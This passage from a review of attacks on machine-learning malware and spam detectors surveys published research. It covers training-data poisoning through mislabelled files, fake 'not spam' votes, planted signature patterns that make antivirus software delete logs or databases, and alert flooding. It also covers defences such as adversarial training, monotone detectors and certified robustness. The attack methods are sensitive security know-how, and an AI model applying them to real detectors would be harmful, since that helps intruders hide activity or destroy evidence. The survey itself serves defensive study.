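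Li and colleagues concluded from the research available in 2021 that removing suspicious training files works against attackers who know only part of the defence, but not against those who know all of it. They found no defence that worked against all poisoning attacks, and researchers had studied poisoning much less than evasion.

### Getting files mislabelled

Severi and colleagues assumed that attackers can't control the votes of antivirus engines. In September 2026, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* challenged that assumption. Because many engines rely on short patterns of bytes, a tiny edit to a program can change their verdict while barely changing the features a learned detector uses. If a vendor trains a detector on wrongly labeled, edited copies of a program, the detector may misclassify the original too. This attack needs no trigger, but it affects only the programs the attacker has chosen.

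The researchers labelled files with 13 antivirus engines and counted a file as harmless only if all 13 agreed. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and retrained eight detectors on the poisoned data. With 100 mislabelled copies of each target, the detectors misclassified an average of 92% of the targets. The copies of each target made up 0.06% of the training data, and the copies of all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. Even with five copies per target, the detectors misclassified 56% of the targets.

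The attack still had a success rate of at least 82% against six published defences, including outlier filters. Most of these defences look for files with unusual features, but the poisoned files closely resembled ordinary programs.

A check on VirusTotal gave more mixed results. After the researchers altered 30 harmless programs, the average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to about 26, enough for most dataset builders to label them malicious. After they altered 30 pieces of malware, the average fell from 52 to 29. Under the five-engine threshold that Joyce and colleagues used, a typical one of these files would still be labelled malicious. The study therefore shows that an outsider can get harmless software labelled malicious on a real service, but not that they can get malware labelled harmless. The researchers also assume that a vendor collects the altered files and trains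 on them.

The effect of training a detector on altered malware depends heavily on the labels. In May 2026, Košťál and Jureček published a dataset of about 78,000 malicious programs that they had altered with five attack tools. One part of the dataset is sorted by malware family and the other by malware type, such as spyware. They retrained a detector on different amounts of this altered malware and varied the share mislabeled as harmless.

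In the family part, the original detector missed 26.1% of altered malware. When mislabelled altered files made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%, but its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed at 0.996 on ordinary files. When the same altered files were labelled correctly, they usually made the detector better at catching altered malware, and defenders can add such files deliberately. The detector generally still improved with 10% of the labels wrong, but became worse with 20% wrong.

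On this evidence, altered malware that 29 engines still flag would tend to strengthen a detector. But the 92.8% figure probably overstates the danger to a commercial product, because the family part contains few kinds of malware. A detector trained on that part found only 27.5% of the malware in the other, more varied part. On the more varied part, the original detector already missed 72.9% of altered malware, and it still improved when 20% of the added files had wrong labels.

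*Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends three defences for training data, but its experiments don't test them against the attack:

- Vendors can record where each file came from and trust public uploads less than files from their own collections. However, they use public uploads precisely because their own collections don't cover enough software.
- They can limit how many near-identical files enter the training set, since the attack depends on many copies of each target. Legitimate programs also come in many similar versions, and an attack with only five copies per target may stay below the limit.
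- They can examine a file more closely when the engines disagree or its label suddenly changes, for example by running it in a sandbox or asking an analyst. Analysts have time for only a small share of the files.

Waiting before accepting a label also helps, because it gives antivirus companies time to correct early mistakes. Joyce and colleagues waited a month or more before calling a file harmless. However, waiting also means the detector learns about new software later. Neither waiting nor closer review stops a clean-label backdoor, because the files are harmless and their labels are already correct.

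### Attempts to poison filters in use

The clearest evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory comes from email. Large webmail services let users vote on whether a message is spam, and their filters learn from the votes. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at one large provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam from hacked accounts they controlled. The false votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers keep sending from the same addresses for longer. The researchers' method identified 1.1 million accounts that may have taken part, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

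Spammers have also tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), by a Google researcher, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not report whether any of them changed the filter's verdicts.

None of the studies of malware detectors described here reports a backdoor in a commercial product. This is only weak evidence that commercial products have no backdoors, because a detector with a backdoor works normally until someone uses the trigger.

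Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any one user or small group. This works well against a few very active accounts, but less well against an attacker with a million hacked accounts, each of which can cast a few votes and stay below the limit. A provider then also has to find accounts that act together, as Ramachandran and colleagues did.

Before releasing a new version of a detector, a company can also run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and investigate large differences in their results. Bursztein suggests keeping a "golden" dataset of trusted examples that every new version must classify correctly. Both tests should catch broad damage, such as a filter that has started to reject a third of legitimate email.

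Testing a detector on a trusted dataset or comparing two versions on live traffic is much less likely to catch a backdoor. The poisoned detectors in Severi and colleagues' study were almost as accurate on ordinary files as the clean ones, with an average difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. In Košťál and Jureček's experiment, a trusted dataset would have revealed the backdoor only if it had included altered malware. A company can add such files for attack tools it knows about, but it can't add examples of a trigger that only the attacker knows. Comparing two versions on live traffic doesn't help either if the attacker waits until after the release to send malware with the trigger.

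## Making harmless activity look malicious

An attacker can use false alarms to block a rival's software or, as in the attack on SpamBayes, a rival's email. False alarms can also help destroy evidence or hide an intrusion. An intruder who has been guessing passwords might want the antivirus program to delete the log that recorded the guesses. Someone copying a customer database might set off thousands of alerts elsewhere in the network so that analysts don't get to the alert about the database.

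Researchers have studied these attacks much less than evasion, partly because a false alarm seems less serious. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of faults in malware detectors built into computer hardware, distinguishes faults that make a detector miss malware from faults that cause a flood of false alarms. It classes a fault that does both as evasion, because it treats a missed detection as a security failure and a false alarm as only a burden. But real attacks are so rare that false alarms can outnumber correct ones and make a detector useless.

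### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 99% of the malicious ones. It raises 99 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
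| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of events that are malicious), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one correct alarm a day, while lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 false alarms.

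*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. Its example was a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected administrators to learn to ignore such a detector, even if it raised few enough alarms for them to check every one. Similarly, the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

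Alert overload remains a problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites measurements from a security team that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were real attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. According to *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026), overloaded analysts often ignore alerts, turn off rules or pass the alerts to colleagues.

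An attacker can cause the same overload on purpose. If the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate normally raises about 1,100 alerts a day, an attacker who triggers 9,000 more false ones reduces the share of alerts that are real from 9% to 1%, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

### Ordinary mistakes

Many false alarms are not caused by attackers. Canale notes that they usually come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access to repair a failed service. New kinds of scanner make similar mistakes. *MalTool* (2026) tested scanners on harmless tools written for AI agents, and in most categories two of the scanners typically flagged from 30% to more than 50% of the tools. *SkillGate* (2026) examined instruction files for coding agents and found that two simpler scanners often flagged harmless documentation because it contained security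 terms.

In a deliberate attack, someone shapes a harmless item or activity to set off the detector. An analyst may be unable to tell from the alert alone whether a false alarm was caused deliberately or was an ordinary mistake by the detector. Attackers can also learn from ordinary mistakes which harmless things cause alarms.

### Misleading systems that write signatures

In the mid-2000s, analysts could not write signatures fast enough to stop worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. So researchers built systems that collected suspicious network traffic and wrote signatures from it automatically. One of them, Polygraph, could reportedly work even if 80% of the traffic it collected had nothing to do with the worm.

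Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed that this tolerance applied only to accidental noise. Their simulated worm sent a fake message with each copy of itself. The fake message looked suspicious but lacked the bytes every working copy needed, and Polygraph learned from both the copies and the fakes.

One type of Polygraph signature adds up scores for short pieces of text, much as a naive Bayes spam filter does for words. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of ordinary web requests, and the fake messages make it appear in half of the suspicious traffic. Its score is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.6, far below the 8.5 that the worm's own bytes might score. But if the fake messages contain six overlapping fragments of the phrase, each fragment scores about 1.6. An ordinary request containing the whole phrase then scores about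 9.7, more than the worm. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks a tenth of ordinary requests.

In the most successful test, with one fake message for every copy of the worm, the signature flagged 11.74% of ordinary requests at the highest threshold that still caught the worm. Raising the threshold any further made it miss every copy. Polygraph's two other types of signature were harder to spoil. With one fake message per copy, the attack defeated all three types at once in 20% to 44% of runs, depending on the phrases used; with two, it defeated them in 62% to 85%. Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public.

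Disrupting legitimate traffic can also be the attacker's main aim. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) gave the name "allergy attack" to manipulation that makes a signature generator block the traffic of the network it protects. For example, an attacker might send an online shop worm-like traffic containing text found in every customer's order. If the generator turns that text into a signature, the shop's firewall blocks its customers' orders.

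One defence is to test each new signature on recordings of normal traffic and discard any that match. Chung and Mok later argued that this check fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and devised two attacks that it could not stop. One difficulty is that normal traffic changes. A recording made in May contains no requests for a page that the shop launches in June, so a signature that blocks the new page would pass the test.

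### Crafted files sent to antivirus companies

Antivirus companies also automate much of their work, and in 2013 somebody tried to exploit this. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes the campaign from Microsoft's side. Between 6 March and 12 April, an unknown sender used Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to submit about 300 altered copies of harmless files to VirusTotal. Each copy contained fragments of antivirus signatures. Nobody had ever seen these altered files on a real computer, so they were unlikely to be ordinary mistakes.

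The crafted files exploited vendors' trust in each other's verdicts. A fragment could cause one company's product to flag a file, and other companies would then treat that verdict as evidence and write their own signatures. Microsoft's system mistook the files for disguised malware and produced a signature that matched harmless code, which caused a false positive. A partner company that had copied a signature also had a false positive.

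From 29 April, the sender submitted about 2,000 junk files, apparently to find weaknesses in the signatures. Some of Microsoft's signatures relied on a short checksum, and two different files could have the same checksum. A signature written for a junk file could therefore also match a legitimate program, and in one case this nearly caused a false positive. Batchelder and Jia warned that an attacker could use the same weakness to get a chosen company's software blocked. They searched three months of records for signs that this had already happened and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive.

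Microsoft responded by requiring a much stronger match for that type of signature and by detecting crafted clean files automatically. It also stopped its automated rules from giving weight to other companies' detections, and called on vendors to state where the samples they share come from. These measures reduce the chance that one planted false alarm spreads through the industry. They may also slow the spread of correct warnings about new malware, which is the reason vendors share files and verdicts.

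### Planting malware patterns in harmless data

An attacker who can alter a harmless file can often get it flagged as malicious. Kozák and Jureček (2025) did this in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* by reversing the goal of existing evasion tools. The tools added content from malware instead of harmless software, used the gradient to raise the file's score instead of lowering it, and stopped when the detector classified the file as malicious. The altered harmless files fooled detectors about as often as disguised malware did, and they did more damage when used to poison training data.

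In the earlier toy detector, a program with one help menu scores −1.6. Adding code that looks like file encryption raises the score by 2.0 to 0.4, and the detector flags it. A monotone detector doesn't prevent this, since added features can still raise the program's score.

Signatures have a similar weakness. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues worked out byte patterns that five antivirus scanners used to recognise malware, then copied them into harmless Windows programs. The scanners flagged 68% of the resulting files on average, ranging from 23% for one product to 95% for another. The more vulnerable products looked for the pattern without checking whether the surrounding code was malicious. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reported an average success rate of 81% on the nine products in which they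 could trigger false alarms.

Many programs store text that outsiders send them, so an attacker can plant a pattern in files that an outsider usually can't edit. A server may write the username from a failed login into a log, and an email program may keep all of a user's messages in one file. Wressnegger and colleagues showed that a planted pattern could make antivirus software remove a login log, including the evidence of password guessing. They also made products quarantine or delete an inbox and block access to a browser's stored logins. A planted pattern may get past a company's mail filter if the filter and the antivirus program come from different vendors, since few signatures are the same across products.

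In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) extended this attack to company databases. They planted a pattern through ordinary web requests and forms, and Microsoft Defender deleted the log or the whole database that contained it. Kaspersky's product for Linux had the same weakness. Microsoft's patch in April 2023 stopped the remote deletion of databases but not every form of the attack. Kaspersky issued no patch at the time but said it planned improvements.

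Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* reports that attackers could still exploit both products after the patches, but that they first need access to the files or databases. Very little access may be enough, though. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* gives the example of someone who registers on a website with the pattern in their name.

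Bar and Cohen found that three products that use machine learning, from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, were not vulnerable to this method, but Kozák and Jureček's results show that learned models aren't generally safe from false-alarm attacks. All of these were researchers' demonstrations. In a real case in 2014, Microsoft's antivirus software removed a copy of Bitcoin's transaction record because it contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned. Wressnegger and colleagues say it is unclear who or what was behind the incident.

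### Burying a real alert

Attackers can use alert flooding without knowing how a detector works internally if they know something that reliably triggers it. In a test described in *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025), a simple flood of network messages aimed at four sensors produced more than 103,000 alerts. But those alerts were nearly identical, so a security team could group them and treat them as one event. A flood also shows the team that something is wrong. To hide an intrusion for long, an attacker would need varied alerts that each look worth investigating.

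The damage depends on how many alerts a team can examine. If analysts pick 200 alerts at random from the 1,100 in the earlier example, they have an 18% chance of examining any particular one. After the attacker adds 9,000 more, the chance falls to 2%.

Software that limits the number of alerts can cause a similar loss. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded attacks through a system of five models that delivered at most ten alerts per period. Four of the five models had flagged both alerts that pointed to a real attack, but the system discarded both because earlier alerts had already filled the queue. Raising the limit recovered them. In a second dataset, the system kept the alerts for both attack campaigns with a limit of ten but lost them with a limit of five. No attacker filled the queue on purpose in these tests, but the first case shows that triggering ten alerts might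 be enough to hide a real attack.

The study also distinguishes creating extra work for defenders from evading detection. An attacker who pads an intrusion with irrelevant activity may cause more alerts without making the intrusion harder to detect. If the malicious program itself generates the padding, the padding can even trigger an alert about that program.

*Email bombing exposed* (Geronikolou and Traill, 2025) describes an incident in which an attacker flooded employees' inboxes with email, and unusual network activity followed. The incident is only an analogy for flooding people with alerts, because the attacker sent emails.

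### What it costs to prevent false alarms

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Companies therefore try to suppress false alarms, and an attacker can exploit each method they use.

An allowlist names programs or activities that should not cause an alarm. Analysts often add such exceptions, called exclusions, to individual detection rules. For example, if a backup program keeps triggering a rule, an analyst may exclude any program with that name. An attacker can then give malware the same name.

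Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique. An attacker could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location just by choosing a suitable filename. Another 33% named protected locations, where an attacker would need special privileges to put a file.

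These figures come from an automated method that was right about 83% of the time when it identified an exclusion, and they don't include changes that companies make privately. The explanation is still convincing, because people add exclusions when false alarms become a nuisance and nobody is responsible for removing them later. An expiry date, or a rule that exclusions must name a protected location, would limit the risk but create more work and bring back some false alarms.

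A company can instead act only on alerts that seem serious or certain. Bad Rabbit's first nine victims lost their files under such a policy. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that 1.9% of the low-severity and informational alerts from customers' computers were real incidents, which a team that ignores such alerts would miss. Intezer sells software that investigates every alert, so it has an interest in the result. Waiting for several detectors to agree also gives an attacker more time, and evading one of them may be enough to prevent agreement.

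Human review can stop a product from deleting a database because of a planted pattern, but it is slow. At five minutes per alert, 1,100 alerts a day take 92 hours of work, and 10,100 take more than 840. Ransomware may finish encrypting a computer before an analyst opens the case. A product can quarantine a suspicious file before an analyst reviews it, and the file can be restored if it turns out to be harmless. But if the file is a login log, security tools that read it to block password guessing may stop working until somebody restores it.

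## Training and designing detectors that are harder to fool

Quarantine and human review limit the damage after a detector makes a mistake. Developers can also try to make mistakes rarer by changing what the detector learns from or how it computes its score. These changes are mainly meant to stop attackers from evading detection by adding harmless features.

### Training on disguised malware

The most common remedy is adversarial training. Developers disguise malware themselves, label it correctly and train the detector on it. In mathematical terms, they look for the detector settings θ that achieve:

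min over θ of the average, over all training files (x, y), of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is a file's feature list, y is its correct label, and Δ(x) is the set of changed versions we assume the attacker can make. The loss L grows as the detector's score f(x′) for a changed version x′ moves away from the correct label. The inner part (max) finds the change that fools the detector most, and the outer part (min) adjusts the detector to do better against that change.

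In one round of training the earlier toy detector, the developers might assume that an attacker can add at most ten harmless features to the ransomware that scores 3.5. Each one lowers the score by 0.6, so the worst allowed change is to add all ten, which gives −2.5. The developers label this version "malicious", add it to the training data and update the detector. Suppose the update halves the weight of each harmless feature, from −0.6 to −0.3. The disguised ransomware now scores 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5, and the detector flags it. The next round starts with a new search for the worst change, because the weights are different.

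An attacker who adds twelve features still evades the detector, with a score of −0.1, because the developers allowed for only ten. The update can also cause false alarms. For example, it raises the score of a legitimate backup program from −1.6 to 0.2 if the program encrypts many files, contacts an unknown server and has six harmless features.

When a detector has thousands of features, developers can't check every allowed change, so they use an attack to search for changes that fool it. The protection this gives depends on which attack they use. In the PhantomCall experiments, fine-tuning on manipulated files helped the call-graph detector a great deal, but the attack still succeeded against MalConv 81% of the time.

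### REPLICANT as an attack and as a defence

*REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, tests a new attack on Android detectors and then uses it for adversarial training. Like Pierazzi and colleagues, the researchers disguised malware by transplanting code from harmless apps, but in their attack a software agent chooses the code. The attacker first trains the agent on a surrogate model, using reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent either transplants more code or submits the app to the detector. It gets a large reward if the detector labels the app harmless, and a small penalty for each transplant and each failed submission.

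The trained agents attacked seven detectors, each built with three different sets of features. The agents received only labels, not scores, and could submit each app up to twenty times. On average they got 78.8% of the malware through, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier attack under the same conditions. Agents whose surrogate had the same design and features as the target succeeded 96.6% of the time and needed an average of 3.6 submissions. With a surrogate that differed in design, features and training period, the success rate was still 73.0%.

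Much of this success came from adjusting to the detector's outputs. When the researchers disguised apps using only the surrogate and then tested them on the target, only 43.3% evaded detection. The researchers had worked out in advance how each transplant affects an app's features, so they ran the experiments on feature lists. The results therefore assume that the transplants would also work in actual apps.

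To harden a detector, the researchers ran 15 rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained a new agent against the current detector, then retrained the detector on the disguised apps the agent had produced while learning. For comparison, they hardened other detectors with an older attack based on Pierazzi and colleagues' work. They then tested all the hardened detectors against attackers with full access, who could see the scores.

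| Attack used for hardening | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the older attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The older attack always picks the code that lowers the score most, so its disguises resemble each other, and a detector trained on them learns to resist only a few. An agent that is still learning tries many different combinations. Hardening the detectors with REPLICANT reduced the average success rate of both attacks to below 17%, but one of the seven detectors still missed 51% of the malware disguised with the older attack.

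Hardening also made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary detection, lowering their average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100.

The protection shrank quickly when the attacker had code that the defender had not used. The researchers repeated the hardening with half of their collection of transplantable code, then gave the attacker increasing amounts of the other half. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% with the original half to 91.3% with the whole collection, even though the extra code was just more material from harmless apps and not a new technique. A vendor can't collect in advance every piece of harmless code that an attacker might find, which seriously limits what adversarial training can do.

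### Updating a hardened detector

Detectors also need regular updates to keep up with drift, the gradual change in malware and ordinary software. Developers often ignore drift when they test detectors. *DeepTrust* (2025) says researchers usually assess Android detectors under steady, idealised conditions. It describes a public benchmark and competition that a European research network set up in response.

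The REPLICANT experiments covered three years of drift. The standard way to keep up with drift is active learning, in which the detector is retrained on the new apps it is least certain about, once they have correct labels. The researchers did this every month with 400 apps. In the table, the F1 score is an average over the three years, and the last two columns give REPLICANT's success rate.

| Detector | F1 score | Attacker with full access | Attacker who sees only labels |
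|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened, ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, modified updates | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did little to stop the attack. They also undid part of the protection in hardened detectors, because the new training data contained no disguised malware. The modified procedure added one round of adversarial training to each update, in which the researchers disguised the month's new malware and added the results to the training data. This preserved nearly all of the protection and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary updates.

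The success rates below 1% probably make the hardened detectors look safer than they are. The agents in this test kept the strategies they had learned at the start, but a real attacker would keep learning. The 9.9% success rate in the earlier test came from agents that had trained against the hardened detectors. The modified updates also don't help against unfamiliar code unless the vendor finds that code and adds it to its own attack.

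### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Adversarial training tends to reduce the influence of harmless features. A monotone detector gives them no influence at all. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the simplest version, which flags a file if:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d ≥ |b|, where every weight w is zero or more

Whenever a training step makes a weight negative, the software sets it back to zero. Every feature then either raises the sum or leaves it unchanged. In the toy detector, the weight of harmless features becomes 0, and the ransomware scores 3.5 no matter how many help menus its author adds. Harmless files still help set b, the amount of suspicious evidence the detector requires, during training.

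The same idea works for MalConv. Because the network keeps only each filter's strongest response, extra bytes at the end of a file can raise a response but can't lower it. If none of these responses has a negative weight, the score can't fall either. Fleshman and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could append any number of bytes, and the attacker's success rate dropped to almost 0%. A spam filter built the same way caught all disguised spam when the attacker could only add words.

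A monotone detector is less accurate because harmless features often carry useful information. The toy backup program scores 2.0 on a monotone detector, and its harmless features can't lower that score. The vendor could raise the threshold above 2.0 to avoid the false alarm, but the detector would then miss any malware that only encrypts files and contacts an unknown server.

Estimates of this loss in detection performance vary. Incer and colleagues proposed monotone malware detectors in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes the loss for those detectors as significant. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports a more encouraging result. Its network without negative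 weights had a false positive rate of 0.75% and missed 6.29% of malware. That false positive rate is still several times the 0.1% that many detection tasks require.

Microsoft avoids much of the loss by using monotone models alongside ordinary ones. It introduced the first of them into its antivirus cloud service in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues, and had three by the following July. Microsoft acknowledges that monotone models catch less malware overall, but they catch some that the other models miss. Some criminals, for example, impersonate real companies to obtain certificates, then use them to sign malware. An ordinary model may treat a valid signature as evidence that a file is harmless, while a monotone model ignores it. According to Microsoft, one of the three protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

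Microsoft also says that this design is key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance. Added text can't lower a monotone model's score, but it can still lower the scores of Microsoft's ordinary models. Because Microsoft combines the results of all its models, the final verdict isn't automatically protected. The figure of 200,000 devices suggests that the monotone models are useful in practice, although Microsoft doesn't give their false positive rate.

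A monotone detector doesn't protect against an attacker who removes suspicious features. The attacker can rewrite the parts of the malware that raise the score or, without the source code, pack the program, which hides its contents until it runs. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to behavioural analysis.

The guarantee also fails if the detector computes separate scores for "malicious" and "harmless" and turns them into probabilities with the usual formula, called softmax:

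probability of malicious = eᵐ ÷ (eᵐ + eʰ)

Here m is the malicious score and h is the harmless one. If m is 3 and h is 1, the probability is 88%. An attacker who adds features that raise h to 5 reduces the probability to 12%, although m hasn't changed and no weight is negative. Detectors that choose among several categories often work this way, which makes monotone designs harder to use against targeted evasion. Fleshman and colleagues suggest giving each category its own yes-or-no detector, but this provided only limited protection in their tests on images.

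Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that organisers of a malware evasion competition supplied a non-negative version of MalConv with this flaw, and that they themselves could not reproduce Fleshman and colleagues' results. The near-zero evasion rate for MalConv therefore needs independent confirmation.

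### Features that an attacker can lower

Non-negative weights are useful only if an attacker can't lower a feature's value by adding content to a file. Gimenez and colleagues point out that many of EMBER's features can be lowered this way. One set records each character's share of the readable text in a file, so an attacker can reduce the share of "e" by adding text that doesn't contain it.

One test used eight attacks on each of 200 malicious Windows programs. Monotone boosted trees using EMBER's features caught 73.5% of the programs under all eight attacks, while ordinary boosted trees caught slightly more, 75.0%. The monotone design reduced accuracy without adding any protection.

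Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports. No attack succeeded against the monotone trees when they used these features. But the trees scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one only 76.2% of the time, compared with 97.5% for ordinary trees using EMBER's features.

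The proposed method, ERDALT, tries to lose less information by combining features. For example, if an attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job, the count of the first function falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1. A detector that relies on the first count is therefore easy to fool, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations from pairs of original and disguised files and passes them to a monotone neural network.

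The method also comes with a proof. Let δ be the effect of one change on the feature list, and let A be the step that combines the features. Training requires A(δ) ≥ 0 for every known change. Because A only adds up weighted features, the effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects:

A(x + δ₁ + δ₂ + …) = A(x) + A(δ₁) + A(δ₂) + … ≥ A(x)

Therefore, no sequence of known changes can lower the monotone network's input or score. The proof holds only if the list of the attacker's possible changes is complete and each change affects every program's features in the same way. In practice, ERDALT learned from 1,033 disguised files, so Gimenez and colleagues describe its robustness as experimental rather than proven.

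The next table compares ERDALT with two other defences that learned from the same number of disguised files. All three used EMBER's features. A random forest is a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Model | Defence | Ranking quality | Malware that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Neural network | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Neural network | ERDALT and adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
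| Random forest | None | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | Adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Random forest | Removing every feature that an attack had lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

The simplest defence, removing the features that attacks had lowered, did better than ERDALT on both measures. Adversarial training gave about as much protection as ERDALT and better ranking quality. ERDALT's structure does show which changes it resists and why, but these results give a vendor little reason to prefer it.

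The tests were also fairly mild. Each attack had one minute per file, and ranking quality is a poor guide to how much malware a detector catches at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Android defences looked similarly strong until 2025, when a new attack designed for features that are all zeros or ones reached much higher success rates. Against one defence that combined adversarial training with a second model that looks for manipulated apps, earlier gradient attacks had succeeded less than 17% of the time. The new attack succeeded about 95% of the time with no limit on the number of changes. Several defences that relied on a second model without adversarial training failed completely after 20 changes.

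Part of that 95% is due to rules that favored the attacker. The attack edited lists of features and could delete features as well as add them, so with unlimited changes it could in principle turn a malicious app's list into an exact copy of a harmless app's list. No detector could flag that copy without also flagging the harmless app. The failures after 20 changes are more worrying, though some of those changes might also be impossible in a working app.

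### A guarantee by majority vote

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular file, within a stated limit, can alter the detector's verdict on it. The proof covers future attacks that stay within that limit, whereas testing against existing attacks can't rule out that a better one will succeed.

One way to get such a proof is to split the file into windows, have the detector judge each one separately, and take a majority vote. Suppose a file has 100 windows of equal size, and the detector labels 70 "malicious" and 30 "harmless". An attacker who overwrites a window can change that window's label but no other. In the worst case, overwriting 19 windows flips 19 "malicious" labels, which still leaves a majority of 51 to 49 for "malicious". Overwriting 20 could produce a tie. The proof for this file therefore covers any change to up to 19 windows, whatever the attacker writes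 there and however much the attacker knows about the detector.

If each window has 512 bytes, one continuous stretch of up to 9,216 bytes can touch at most 19 windows. A stretch of 9,216 bytes is as long as 18 windows, but it touches 19 if it starts partway through one.

This argument assumes that the attacker overwrites bytes without shifting them. Inserting one byte at the start of the file shifts every later byte by one. This changes the contents of all 100 windows, so the certificate no longer applies.

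Gibert and colleagues use this voting method, which they call derandomised smoothing, and partly solve the problem of shifted bytes. Before splitting a program into windows, their software pads each section with zeros until its length is a multiple of the window size. If an attacker inserts new material between two sections, the old windows keep their contents and votes, and the new material only adds votes. In the example, an attacker could add 39 windows that all vote "harmless", and the program would still be classified as malicious by 70 votes to 69. An insertion in the middle of a section would still shift the rest of that section.

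They trained MalConv to classify 512-byte windows and tested it on Windows programs of up to one megabyte. The table shows the share of test files that the detector classified correctly and could certify against changes of different sizes.

| Size of the change, as a share of the original file | Overwritten bytes | Added bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
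| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | not tested | 0% |

The method also worked well against actual attacks. When the attacker added sections copied from harmless programs, ordinary MalConv's detection rate on 500 malicious files fell from 94.2% to 26.2%. The voting version's rate fell only from 96.8% to 96.2%, though a combination of several attacks reduced it to 85.2%.

However, an attacker can defeat the vote by adding harmless material equal in size to the original file. Gibert and colleagues confirmed that detection falls considerably at that point. Malware authors can easily double a file's size, since victims rarely know how large a program should be. The certificate means that attackers must make bigger changes, which other parts of a security product may detect, but evasion is still possible.

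### Certificates for other kinds of change

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies files against bytes inserted, deleted or replaced anywhere in the file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies a file's feature list instead. The accuracy figures in this table come from different datasets, so they show how much accuracy each method loses but not which detector is best.

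| Method | Example of what it certifies | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
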